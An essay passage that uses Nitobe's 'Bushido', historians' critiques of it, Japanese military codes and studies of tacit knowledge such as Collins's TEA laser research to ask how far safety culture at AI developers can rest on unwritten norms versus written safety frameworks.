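# Unwritten professional codes and written safety frameworks: Nitobe's bushido and safety culture at AI labs

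## What did Nitobe say about an unwritten code?

Bushido, "the way of the warrior", is the ethical code traditionally ascribed to the samurai, the warrior class that ruled Japan until the 1860s. It became famous abroad mainly through a short book that the Japanese scholar Nitobe Inazō wrote in English and published in 1899. In the thirteenth edition of *Bushido*, Nitobe (1908) called the code "unuttered and unwritten". On this account, samurai learned how to behave from parents, teachers, stories and one another rather than from a founding document.

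Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about the dangers of their models and the precautions they promise to take. But no document settles every choice an engineer makes in a working day, and newcomers learn much of the rest from colleagues. This raises the questions of whether safety can rest on norms passed from person to person, how quick turnover and fast hiring affect those norms, and what writing adds. Nitobe's book bears on these questions because it describes an unwritten code at length and explains why he expected it to die out.

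### Terms

An unwritten code is a set of shared rules of conduct that members of a group learn from example and correction, with no authoritative text. Members may write a good deal about the rules, as long as nobody can settle an argument by citing a text.

Tacit knowledge is what a competent person knows how to do but hasn't fully put into words, or can't. Apprenticeship means learning a trade by working beside experienced practitioners who correct the learner, whether or not anyone calls it that. Through apprenticeship, a trainee surgeon may learn in the same week how hard to pull on a thread, which is tacit knowledge, and not to blame the nurse for a surgeon's mistake, which is part of an unwritten code.

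The term "safety culture" is much newer than Nitobe's book. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998) says an advisory group introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident and explained it more fully in 1991. The group's definition refers to characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance", and a document on the website of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, still quotes it. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) gives the IAEA's 2016 wording, which covers protection and safety in general rather than nuclear plants alone. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, reports that no universal definition exists and lists blunter ones, including "The way we do things around here".

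The nuclear definition of safety culture builds success into the term, so a careless organisation has no safety culture rather than a bad one. A more useful definition is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Much of this works without deliberation. Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, says that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". Nitobe similarly called bushido "an unconscious and mute influence".

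A safety framework, by contrast, is a published document in which an AI developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that a California law, SB 53, requires the most advanced developers to publish these frameworks from January 2026. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes them as "documented technical and organizational protocols". The law's findings, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". A statute can require such care but cannot specify in advance everything it will involve.

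### The book and the question behind it

New World Encyclopedia's *Bushido* records that Nitobe (1862–1933) had samurai parents and became a Christian. In his preface, Nitobe describes staying with the Belgian jurist de Laveleye about ten years earlier. On a walk, de Laveleye asked whether Japanese schools really gave no religious instruction. When Nitobe said they gave none, de Laveleye stopped in astonishment and asked, "No religion! How do you impart moral education?"

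Nitobe had no answer ready. He had moral convictions and knew that school had not given them to him, but he concluded that bushido had "breathed them into my nostrils" only when he later analyzed them. His wife also kept asking why particular Japanese customs existed, and during a long illness he wrote down his replies. His initial failure to answer is a small piece of evidence that a well-educated adult can hold an unwritten code firmly without being able to say where it came from.

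Nitobe says his book consists mainly of what people taught and told him in his youth, while Japan was still under feudalism, which he says ended in 1870, when he was about eight. He calls himself a "personal defendant" of Japan and uses many European parallels to win over foreign readers. The book is advocacy, based partly on childhood memory, and critics have doubted its accuracy. However, Etzrodt (2018), in *Nitobe Inazō's Bushido*, compared it with 29 older samurai texts and found that it includes the values they discuss most. The book did win over foreign readers. By 1905 it had reached its tenth edition, and President Theodore Roosevelt had given several dozen copies to friends.

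### The central passage

Early in the first chapter, Nitobe defines bushido as the moral principles that knights "were required or instructed to observe". He then describes the code, making a separate claim in nearly every phrase.

Nitobe says bushido is not a written code. At best, it consists of "a few maxims handed ..." or written by some famous warrior or scholar. In a later chapter, he says young samurai studied the Chinese philosophers Confucius and Mencius as their "principal text-books", and their elders treated the same works as the highest authority in discussion. Samurai therefore had plenty of writing to draw on, but bushido had no binding text of its own. Nitobe also reports a good deal of contempt for people who stopped at reading. One samurai called a literary scholar a "book-smelling sot", and another compared learning to a smelly vegetable that must be boiled repeatedly before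 it is fit for use.

Most of Nitobe's other claims about the code depend on his claim that, because it is unwritten, it has "all the more the powerful sanction of veritable deed". A sanction here is whatever gives a rule its authority. A decree takes its authority from whoever issued it, and keeps some authority on paper even if everyone ignores it. An unwritten rule takes its authority only from the conduct of the people who live by it. Nitobe thinks this makes the rule stronger, but he does not argue the point. It also makes the rule vulnerable, because nothing else supports it if respected men start to behave badly.

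Nitobe describes the code as "an organic growth of decades and centuries of military career", not the product of "one brain, however able" or of one famous life. He declines to name a time and place for its origin. He ties its rise to that of Yoritomo, the warlord who came to power late in the twelfth century, but adds that its germs were older.

The career in that last phrase belongs to the warrior class, though the phrase is easy to misread as praise for the long-serving soldier. No individual career lasts for centuries, Nitobe has just ruled out a single life as the code's source, and elsewhere in the book he writes of "the past career of a people". He is describing how long the code took to form, which leaves open how long one person needs to learn it, and a samurai boy could do so in fifteen years.

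Nitobe comes closest to a general theory of professions when he explains why warriors needed a code. Samurai had great privileges, belonged to different clans and were always ready to fight, so they "soon felt the need of a common standard of behavior". He compares them with physicians, who limit competition among themselves by professional courtesy, and with lawyers, who sit in courts of honour when a colleague violates etiquette. On this view, rivals in the same dangerous trade develop a code because each needs to know what the others will not do.

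Nitobe finally compares bushido to the English constitution, which has no single master document and is scattered across statutes, judgments and customs. He suggests that bushido perhaps holds the same position in ethics. But he notes that England has Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that set limits on the king, and the Habeas Corpus Act, which lets a prisoner make a court examine the grounds for detention. Bushido had "nothing to compare" with either, so a samurai, unlike an English subject, could not point to a text that his ruler had broken. Japan's rulers did issue military statutes early in the seventeenth century, but their thirteen short articles dealt mostly with marriages, castles and leagues and contained little about conduct.

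### A sentence that Nitobe did not write

Many readers find this passage online in a shortened form that ends with "In order to become a samurai this code has to be mastered." LibreTexts' *Bushido*, a chapter in a free humanities reader, attributes the sentence to Nitobe, but it appears nowhere in the 1908 edition of his book on Project Gutenberg. Nitobe writes of mastering a swordsman's art, and of an educated man as master of table manners and the tea ceremony, but never of mastering the code. Further down the same page, LibreTexts reprints the original passage without the sentence.

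The extra sentence seems to have entered through an online encyclopaedia article that other sites copied. New World Encyclopedia adapted the article in about November 2007, and its quotation ends at "military career". The quotation ends at the same place in a copy on Fandom, a host of volunteer-written wikis, and that copy cites a doctoral thesis from 2011. Later versions include the extra sentence, so somebody most likely added it in 2011 or afterwards, more than a century after the book appeared. An editor's gloss that slipped inside the quotation marks would explain the addition much better than a lost early edition would, because Nitobe says that his revisions mostly added concrete examples.

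The shortened version has other problems. Changing "knights" to "samurai" is harmless, but leaving out the maxims written by a warrior makes the code look more purely oral than it is in Nitobe's account. "Mastered" also suggests a syllabus that a candidate completes, while Nitobe describes something much closer to an upbringing.

### How a samurai learned

In his chapter on education, Nitobe writes that training was meant first to build character, and that it left "in the shade" the subtler faculties of prudence, intelligence and dialectics. The curriculum included fencing, archery, horsemanship, calligraphy, ethics, literature and history, but not mathematics. Even philosophy served as a practical aid to forming character. This approach rested on a doctrine that Nitobe takes from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, "To know and to act are one and the same." By this doctrine, someone who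 can recite a principle but does not act on it has not yet learned it.

Much of the teaching took place before lessons began or outside them. Nitobe says that "exercise and example" could train courage. Mothers told war stories to infants and scolded a crying boy by asking what he would do when he lost an arm in battle. Parents sent small children with messages to strangers, and in winter had them walk barefoot to their teacher before breakfast. Boys had to visit an execution ground alone at night and leave a mark on the severed head to prove they had been there. The usual correction was shame ("You will be laughed at"). At five a boy received his first real sword in a ceremony, but he then carried a blunt one for years and got weapons sharp enough for any work only at fifteen.

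Nitobe recounts an extreme case of learning by example, taken from a physician's diary. After two young brothers tried to kill the ruler Ieyasu, he sentenced them and their eight-year-old brother to ritual suicide. The eldest wanted the child to go first, to be sure he did it correctly. The boy answered that he had never seen the rite and would like to watch his brothers and then follow them. They explained the rite as they performed it, and he copied them. The episode meets the definition of apprenticeship except that the boy had no second attempt, though Nitobe tells it as a story about composure.

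Teachers had high standing because their task was to form character, which required them to have it themselves. In a maxim that Nitobe quotes, the parent bears the child, and the teacher is the one "who makes me man". Teachers took no fees, because wages suit only services whose results are "definite, tangible, and measurable", and the results of forming character are not. Pupils did bring gifts of money or goods at certain seasons, but as offerings. The teachers were usually poor and proud of it. Nitobe calls them "a living example" of self-control, the discipline he ranks above the others, so pupils could see the code in how their teachers lived.

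Two of the failures Nitobe admits bear directly on bushido's lack of a written text. He writes that it was "a great pity" that there was no clear and general explanation of what honour was. Only a few enlightened people understood it properly. Hot-tempered men drew their swords over imaginary insults, and innocent people died in the name of honour. The second failure concerns *giri*, which first meant duty, what right reason demands, but gradually came to mean a vague sense of what other people expect. People then used it to justify almost anything, including a daughter's prostitution to pay for her father's dissipation. Nitobe blames an artificial society for this change and does not consider whether a written definition would have slowed it. It might have, although the meanings of written words also change.

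### Six predictions

The six predictions below are inferences from Nitobe's book. He did not list conditions for an unwritten code, and he wrote nothing about firms. The predictions are general enough to test against evidence about other groups.

1. People follow the deeds of respected seniors more than they follow texts. This comes from the "sanction of veritable deed" and from the teacher as living example. The telling cases are those in which a document and an admired superior point in different directions. If juniors go with the superior, the prediction holds, whether or not the superior is behaving well; "Virtues are no less contagious than vices," Nitobe remarks. If they keep to the page, it fails.

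2. A code needs long growth, and no single author can found one. Nitobe reports this about bushido, and one case cannot show that every code must grow so slowly. The prediction still has content for a young organisation. Its founder can write down principles in an afternoon, but they should begin to work as a code only after colleagues have lived by them through a fair number of hard cases. A group only a few years old whose members kept a costly norm under pressure would count heavily against it.

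3. A code needs teachers who embody it and some selection of entrants. The selection that Nitobe describes was brutal at first, since constant warfare sorted out "the timid and the feeble", and afterwards it ran through families. Birth is a poor test of character. What it did secure was a decade or more of exposure to the code before the newcomer held a sharp sword. An organisation that hires adults and gives them real power in their first month has to find a substitute for those years, or go without.

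4. Money weakens it. Samurai children grew up ignorant of the value of coins, and Nitobe credits this contempt for money with keeping public men honest. When the government abolished the samurai's fiefs and paid them in bonds, many went into trade, and scarcely one in a hundred succeeded. "The ways of wealth were not the ways of honor," he concludes. His evidence is worse than his conclusion. Those men lost their money through lack of shrewdness, which is not the same as losing their honour. In the same chapter he agrees with the historian Lecky that truthfulness owes much of its growth to commerce, and he cites German exporters, whose unreliability Bismarck complained of in 1880 and who learned within twenty years that honesty pays. A narrower version survives better: money weakens a norm when breaking the norm is profitable, and may strengthen it when customers can see the breach and go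 elsewhere.

5. When the institution that fed a code disappears, the code survives as sentiment without force. European chivalry, Nitobe argues, found a second home in the Church, while bushido lost feudalism and was "left an orphan". He expects it to end as Stoicism did, dead as a system and alive as a virtue. "Without force" goes further than he does, for he also calls bushido "the motor force of our country" and credits it with Japan's victories over China. But one of his own stories shows how such a sentiment can misfire. Students at a college were on strike against a teacher. The director asked them whether the man's character was blameless, in which case they should respect him, or whether he was weak, in which case it was unmanly to push a falling man. The strike collapsed. The students' original complaint had been that the teacher did not know his science, and nothing in the story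 suggests that he learned any.

6. With no charter to invoke, a dissenter can only persuade or make a costly personal protest. The chapter on loyalty does not ask for blind obedience. It despises the flatterer and the man who gives up his conscience to a lord's whim. A samurai who disagreed had to use "every available means" to persuade his master, as Kent does with King Lear. If that failed, the master could deal with him as he liked, and the usual last appeal was for the retainer to shed his own blood as proof that he was sincere. Shigemori, caught between a rebellious father and his sovereign, could only pray for death. Nitobe does not connect any of this with the missing Magna Carta. The connection is an inference, though a fairly short one: these men had strong convictions and no procedure. The book does contain one exception. The *otoko-daté* were popular leaders among the commoners,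 each with hundreds or thousands of sworn followers, and Nitobe calls them "a formidable check" on the samurai. They had no charter either. They had numbers, and they stood outside the class whose code it was.

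## Was the samurai code really unwritten?

The six predictions rest on Nitobe's description of bushido, which most of the historians who have since examined it think is wrong. The predictions would be much weaker if samurai had never shared a code, or had kept a written one all along, but it would matter little if the word "bushido" turned out to be recent.

### The charges

Basil Hall Chamberlain, an emeritus professor of Japanese at the Imperial University of Tokyo, was a blunt early critic. In *The Invention of a New Religion*, Chamberlain (1912) pointed out that four leading European experts had written at length about Japan without mentioning bushido, and that no dictionary contained the word before 1900. He accepted that Japan, like everywhere else, had produced chivalrous individuals, but denied that it had ever had a code of chivalry. He thought people had made up the accounts of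 one "chiefly for foreign consumption", as part of a new religion of loyalty to the emperor that officials were spreading through schools and the army. He also noted that great medieval families placed members on both sides of a war to keep their land whoever won.

The argument from dictionaries shows only that the word was rare, and people can follow a rule they have no name for. Benesch (2011), in the doctoral thesis *Bushido: The Creation of a Martial Ethic in Late Meiji Japan*, gives a better count and a better argument. A 1942 collection of texts on bushido includes 118 documents written before 1868, of which thirteen contain the word and four use it with any regularity. A 1906 collection of "bushido house codes" uses the word three times in 323 pages. Samurai authors had other terms, such as *budō*, "the martial way". Modern editors and translators often turn all of these into "bushido",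 so their readers see one concept where the originals had several.

Benesch then looks for a shared code under any name and finds none. Samurai formed a clearly defined class only for their last 250 years. Even at the end, they made up less than 4 percent of the population in some domains (the territories of feudal lords) and more than 26 percent in others, and Benesch thinks their ethical views varied as much as everybody else's. Benesch dates modern bushido to the late 1880s. The writers who began it had travelled and knew Western languages, and some of them wanted a Japanese equivalent of the English gentleman. Interest in bushido boomed between 1898 and 1914. Japan's national library has a digital archive of books from the reign of the Meiji emperor (1868–1912), and only four of the 202 books with "bushido" in the title or table of contents appeared before 1898.

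Chamberlain blamed officials, while Benesch describes a mixed and fairly progressive group of writers with nobody directing them. Benesch calls the process "organic", which is also Nitobe's word for the growth of the old code. If Benesch is right, an ideal of conduct spread through a whole nation in about twenty years. This counts against the prediction that a code needs long growth, but doesn't refute it, because reading about an ideal is much easier than keeping to it.

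Hurst (1990), in *Death, Honor, and Loyalty*, first questions Nitobe's competence. Nitobe had studied English from the age of nine, had read almost none of the Japanese classics and believed he had coined the word "bushido" himself. Hurst's more interesting objection is that Nitobe's virtues would suit nearly anyone. He writes that a boy who fully lived up to the standards of the Boy Scouts would have made "a damn fine Tokugawa samurai" (the Tokugawa shoguns were Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1867). Hurst accepts that samurai held these values but denies that they held them as a code that any samurai could have recited.

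Etzrodt reports a related objection from the military historian Stephen Turnbull, who says Nitobe presented bushido as a rigid and ancient code that every samurai followed, as if they had all sworn a Hippocratic Oath. This seems unfair, since Nitobe wrote of "a few maxims" and slow growth, which Etzrodt reads as an indirect admission that samurai ethics were diverse. But Etzrodt concedes to Turnbull that Nitobe never told his readers he was describing only his own version of bushido.

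Other evidence comes from what warriors did. In *The Way of Which Warriors?*, Friday (2018) retells a story from a medieval collection about a warrior named Morotō, who agreed on a day for battle with his enemy Koremochi but left the province when he saw he was badly outnumbered. He came back by surprise, burned Koremochi's house and shot the people who ran out. More than eighty died. Koremochi escaped in a serving woman's robe and slaughtered Morotō's men while they were drunk. Yoritomo, the warlord whose rise Nitobe links to that of bushido, had a rival lured to the middle of a bridge for a meeting and killed. Friday finds no sign that contemporaries thought such methods improper. He argues that until about 1600 loyalty worked like a contract, and that in most of the important battles some major commander changed sides, often during the fighting.

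Samurai still disagreed about ethics after the wars ended. In 1701 the lord of a domain called Akō wounded an official inside the shogun's castle, a capital offence, and had to kill himself. Almost two years later, 47 of his former retainers killed the official in revenge. The shogunate ordered those who surrendered to commit suicide. Confucian scholars split over the case, with some putting the law first and others admiring the retainers' motives. Yamamoto Tsunetomo, a samurai whose views later became famous, condemned the retainers for waiting, because the official might have died of an illness in the meantime. The shogun's law determined their sentence, but no text could settle whether they had behaved as samurai should. This fits Nitobe's claim that the code was unwritten, but it fits less well with his picture of a code that samurai carried in their hearts, because the men who judged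 the retainers had all grown up as samurai and gave contradictory answers.

### Twenty-nine texts

Etzrodt suspected that some critics were repeating one another without having compared Nitobe with older samurai writings, so he made the comparison himself. He used texts by 29 authors who lived between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries. Fourteen wrote before the long Tokugawa peace or had fought in the wars that preceded it, and the other fifteen wrote during it. He used only texts available in English translation and left out any that discussed only one value. For each value, he grouped the authors by what they said about it and looked for the group whose views were closest to Nitobe's. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he treated Nitobe's statements as hypotheses that the old texts could refute.

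| Value | Texts for | Texts against | Nitobe's version agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 20 | 0 | a small minority |
| Courage | 16 | 0 | a strong minority |
| Benevolence | 15 | 1 | the majority |
| Acceptance of death | 15 | 0 | a strong minority |
| Filial piety | 14 | 1 | a strong minority |
| Rectitude | 13 | 2 | a strong minority |
| Self-control | 13 | 0 | the majority |
| Honesty | 12.5 | 5.5 | the majority |
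| Respect | 12 | 1 | nobody |
| Honour | 9 | 2 | the majority |
| Modesty | 8 | 0 | (Nitobe has no chapter on it) |

Etzrodt also compared the authors' views on why a samurai should keep the rules. Most of them, like Nitobe, relied on shame in front of other people. Etzrodt concludes that Nitobe described samurai ethics accurately because he had absorbed them at home, very likely from his grandfather. Etzrodt suggests reading Nitobe's book as a late samurai text rather than as a poor work of history.

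The table supports him on which values mattered, but "accurately" is a generous word for Nitobe's account of what samurai meant by them. Nitobe agrees with the majority in five of eleven comparisons, counting the one about shame. On loyalty, the value samurai discussed most, he agrees with three of twenty authors, who put the shogun or the nation first. Most of the others wanted a samurai to respect and obey his own lord, and six wanted him to die for that lord if necessary. Etzrodt's explanation, that feudal lords no longer existed when Nitobe wrote, is plausible, but it means that Nitobe adjusted the central virtue to suit his own time.

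The test was also easy to pass. Etzrodt found three or four positions on most values, so only a quite odd description would match none of them, and he set no threshold in advance for refutation. Hurst's point about the Boy Scouts applies too, since many moral traditions would share most of this list. Most of the translations in the sample come from two translators' anthologies, and Benesch complains that popular writers on the samurai have chosen their texts badly and used terms imprecisely. English-speaking readers of such anthologies mostly know about bushido because of Nitobe, so translators who choose texts to interest them may have tilted the sample towards him.

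Even a perfect sample of moral writing would not reveal how samurai behaved. Friday (2001), in *The Historical Foundations of Bushido*, compares inferring behavior from such writing to working out the sex lives of twentieth-century Georgians from the state's sodomy laws. Etzrodt replies that inferring from bad behavior that warriors had no ethic is just as mistaken. He thinks it more likely that they had one and many failed to keep it. Friday's own story of Koremochi gives Etzrodt some support. Koremochi burned houses and hid in a woman's robe, but during the attack he refused to escape into the mountains because people would remember him as a man who ran away.

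Etzrodt defends Nitobe, but his evidence contradicts Nitobe's claim that the code was "unuttered", a point Etzrodt barely discusses. For six hundred years, samurai wrote about how samurai should behave, and Etzrodt's 29 texts are only a selection of that writing. But samurai never produced a text with authority over all of them. Nitobe was right to call bushido unwritten in that sense, though he was wrong to treat it as one code.

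### What samurai wrote, and for whom

House precepts were advice and orders from the head of a warrior family to his heirs and retainers. Much of the advice was worldly. Hōjō Sōun, a warlord who died in 1519, warned that a sloppy appearance set others a bad example. Takeda Shingen thought a man could avoid shame by saying only 30 percent of what he had to say. Asakura Norikage held that a warrior could put up with being called a dog, because "what is basic for him is to win". Shingen's brother Nobushige, who had earlier helped Shingen overthrow their father, then the lord, began his 99 rules with a ban on treachery to one's lord.

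Such precepts were binding only within one house. Benesch notes that many of the codes attributed to great families of the late sixteenth century seem to date from the middle of the seventeenth, so descendants probably wrote some of them.

The Tokugawa shoguns' statutes applied much more widely. The *Buke Shohatto* of 1615, the short military statutes mentioned earlier, regulated the lords and demanded frugality. The *Shoshi Hatto*, which the shogunate issued in versions from 1632 to 1683, dealt with vassals. It praised loyalty and filial piety and made rectitude a samurai's first concern. This is the closest samurai came to a binding written moral code, and it covers three of the eleven values in Etzrodt's table. A list of virtues also doesn't resolve conflicts between duties, such as the one the Akō retainers faced when loyalty to their dead lord required them to break the shogun's law.

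Daidōji Yūzan (1639–1730) wrote a primer, published after his death, for young samurai who had never seen a war. In it he explained that an ordinary man at first acts bravely because he is afraid of losing his reputation, and after enough repetition becomes brave by habit. Daidōji used the book to teach that courage comes from practice in front of other people, so he can't have thought that reading it would be enough.

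*Hagakure* ("hidden among the leaves"), the most famous samurai text, began as conversation. Yamamoto Tsunetomo, the critic of the Akō retainers, served the lord of the Nabeshima domain. When his lord died in 1700, Tsunetomo wanted to follow him in death, but the law forbade it, so he retired to a hut, where young retainers came to hear him. Between 1710 and 1716 one of them, Tashiro Tsuramoto, recorded their conversations. This resembles the handing down "from mouth to mouth" that Nitobe described, but Tsunetomo had no experience of what he taught, since the last major campaign had ended before he was born. Hurst compares him to a mid-ranking civil servant "who longed to be something more".

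Hardly anyone outside the domain read *Hagakure* until modern times, as Friday points out, so most samurai never heard of it. The imperial army took it up long after the last samurai had lost their privileges. In the 1940s, according to Benesch, the army distributed a heavily abridged pocket edition.

### An army that had not grown up samurai

The Meiji government abolished the samurai class and from 1873 conscripted men of every background. Most recruits were farmers' sons who joined as adults, served for a few years and had none of the childhood training that Nitobe describes. On 4 January 1882 the emperor issued the Imperial Rescript to Soldiers and Sailors, a text of about 2,700 characters that every serviceman had to memorise. In it he told soldiers to remember that duty is heavier than a mountain and death lighter than a feather, and he demanded loyalty to himself in person, obedience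 to superiors, simple living and abstention from politics.

A government that could no longer rely on a samurai upbringing might well turn to recitation instead. But the stress on personal loyalty and the ban on politics make at least as much sense as a response to the rebellion of 1877, when former samurai from Satsuma, in the far southwest, fought the state despite their upbringing and lost to its conscripts.

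Friday describes modern bushido as a propaganda tool for turning people from every level of a feudal society into one nation with one army. He adds that the older authors would have been appalled, because they had written to explain what set samurai apart from commoners. If Benesch's dates are right, though, the Rescript came several years before the modern writing on bushido began, so the army had a written code before it claimed samurai ancestry. In 1912, when soldiers had been memorizing their rescript for thirty years, Chamberlain remarked that the new religion of loyalty still lacked a sacred book, and he expected the emperor's rescripts to become one.

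It is hard to say whether the Rescript improved discipline, because no similar Japanese army went without it. Foreign observers praised the army's treatment of Russian prisoners in the war of 1904–05, but in 1937 its troops massacred prisoners and civilians at Nanjing. The Rescript was the same in both wars, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the officers, the orders or what soldiers saw their comrades get away with.

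The Rescript's ban on politics also failed. In February 1936 a group of young officers, all of whom had memorised the Rescript, murdered several senior figures in Tokyo and claimed to be acting out of loyalty to the emperor. Hurst compares them to the Akō retainers, because in both cases the public sympathised with the motives and the authorities felt they had to punish the crime. The rebels had found a conflict between the Rescript's demands for loyalty and for abstention from politics, and they chose loyalty.

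The army tried again in January 1941 with the *Senjinkun*, a field service code issued under the name of the army minister, Tōjō Hideki. By then the war in China had lasted more than three years. The army had grown to several times its peacetime size, and its leaders worried about looting, rape and violence against officers. The new code gave more specific instructions for conduct in the field and told soldiers never to suffer the shame of being captured alive.

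There is no good evidence that the code made soldiers treat civilians or prisoners better. In Manila in February 1945, troops who had received it killed enormous numbers of civilians. Soldiers did largely obey the clause about capture, and few surrendered until the last months of the war. But they had other reasons not to surrender. Their families would share the disgrace, their officers might shoot them, and many believed that the Allies killed prisoners. The clause that seems to have worked was one that comrades and neighbours already enforced.

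### Why groups write their codes down

One explanation for all this writing is that a group writes down its code when it has grown too large to teach each newcomer in person, or when it has to explain itself to outsiders. Nitobe closely fits the second case, since he wrote in English to answer foreigners' questions. A Japanese writer reprinted in *Basil Hall Chamberlain's Things Japanese and the ‘Invention of a New Religion’* (2022) called bushido "an English creation" and recalled that readers in Japan had taken Nitobe's book for a sort of fiction.

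The evidence linking written codes to the growth of armies is mixed. The codes of 1882 and 1941 were both issued to mass armies full of newcomers. Earlier, house codes spread at roughly the same time as warfare expanded. At Minatogawa in 1336, one of the largest battles of its century, about 700 men died with the defeated commander. At Sekigahara in 1600, the two sides together brought some 150,000 men. But the oldest text in Etzrodt's sample comes from a general who died in 1261, when armies were small, and more than half of the sample comes from the Tokugawa peace, when armies had stopped growing.

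Friday has a better explanation for those peacetime texts. Samurai held the highest rank in society as warriors but had no wars to fight, so they wrote to work out what their purpose was. Their ties to their lords had also become less personal. By 1700 more than 90 percent of them lived in castle towns on stipends, and a lord was more the head of an office than a man they had chosen to follow. Benesch adds that rich commoners put pressure on samurai status by buying privileges such as the right to wear a sword. The growth hypothesis can still explain these texts if personal teaching also broke down when teachers had no battles in which to set an example, but it would then count both expansion and idleness as the same cause and fit nearly any case.

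Friday and Hurst offer a rival explanation, that people write a rule down because others are breaking it. Friday writes that attempts to set standards often appear "in inverse proportion" to how common the behaviour is. This explains Nobushige's rule against treachery at a time when treachery was common, a demand for loyalty five years after a rebellion, and a code of field discipline after years of atrocities. It explains less well why peacetime writers praised courage in battle, since their readers had no battles in which to show courage or fail to.

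The two explanations are hard to separate because fast growth can itself cause misconduct, as it may have done in China. A group that wrote its code down after growing quickly, while its members still behaved well, would support the growth explanation. Friday and Hurst's explanation would be supported by a group that stayed small and started writing only after its members began to behave badly. None of the samurai cases clearly fits either pattern.

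## What can be learned only by working beside a practitioner?

Daidōji Yūzan wrote that young samurai would become brave through practice, but believing this did not make his readers any braver. Several twentieth-century philosophers and sociologists argued that every practice, even one as bookish as algebra, has a part that cannot be learned from a text. If they were right, newcomers to an AI developer could read everything it has written about safety and still have something to learn from colleagues.

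### Why written instructions run out

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't list the features they go by. This is an observation about what people manage to describe, and someone with more patience or better instruments might still be able to describe the rest.

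The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that adding more instructions can never fully convey a skill. He rejected the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it, because consulting rules is itself something people do well or badly. A cook may know many maxims but pick the wrong one, or pick the right one and misjudge whether the sauce is thick enough for it to apply. If picking a rule well required another rule, picking that one well would require yet another, and the cook could never start cooking. Since cooks do cook, they must at some point act well without consulting a rule.

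In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil is correct up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists on having continued in the same way, and every earlier example does fit the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein's answer is that explanations eventually run out, and the pupil then has to rely on training. People who have received the same corrections continue in the same way, and without that agreement the rule would not determine what comes next.

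In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) draws on Wittgenstein for an example from school algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and the same on any day of the week, but that a capital X may mean something different and that x can have different values in different equations. Anyone who tried to write all this down would end up listing every past use of x, and the list wouldn't show how to read the next one. Collins adds that it makes sense to remember the week a teacher taught you to solve equations, but not the week a teacher taught you to use symbols.

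The regress argument shows only that no text is enough for a reader with no training, but a trained cook can learn a new dish from a recipe. It takes observation to find out how much background a reader must already share with the writer, and whether only another person can supply whatever the reader lacks.

### Copying a laser

Collins made such observations. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories from which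 the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although the literature was considerable and several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved somebody moving for a long stay. Go-betweens did not help, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

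Some of this was rivalry. A scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done the work but never enough for others to repeat it. Another said he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". The failures were more instructive when nobody was hiding anything. In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins recalls the trouble with a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, but anyone with only the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to changes in the current) was too high for the laser to work. The diagram was still correct, because the length of a line in a circuit diagram has no meaning.

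The experts didn't always know which details mattered, so people learning from them could pick up their mistakes too. One laser laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that they had to cut the metal very exactly. One British group found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the other two.

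This is a small study of an unreliable machine, and Collins says the field probably suited his point unusually well. The early articles were mostly written to claim priority, so their failure as instructions doesn't prove that better instructions would fail. He mentions one later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. A laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the more complex version of the laser, so people could also find out by trial what they couldn't learn from the articles. A practitioner is rarely the only possible source of tacit knowledge, but learning without one means working it out again from scratch.

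### What a writer could supply with more effort

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it out of texts.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how people relate to one another. They keep secrets, don't know what the reader lacks, haven't noticed that a detail matters, or don't have time to write it down. The position of the capacitor is an example. Someone could write down any one of these details, but probably not all of them at once, because nobody knows in advance what each reader will lack. Having to copy another person's work tends to reveal the missing details. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that the task forced the psychologists to reflect on how much skill and experience the originals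 had involved.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. It can be written down, but the text does not help the learner. Physicists can write equations for balance and engineers can build a machine that applies them, but no person can do the calculations fast enough to stay upright.

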